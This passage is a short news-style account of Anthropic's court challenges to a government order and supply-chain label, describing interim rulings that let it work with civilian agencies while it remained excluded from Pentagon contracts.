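Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, based on a different law, while it considered the case. Under these interim rulings, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but was excluded from Pentagon contracts. The rulings concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.
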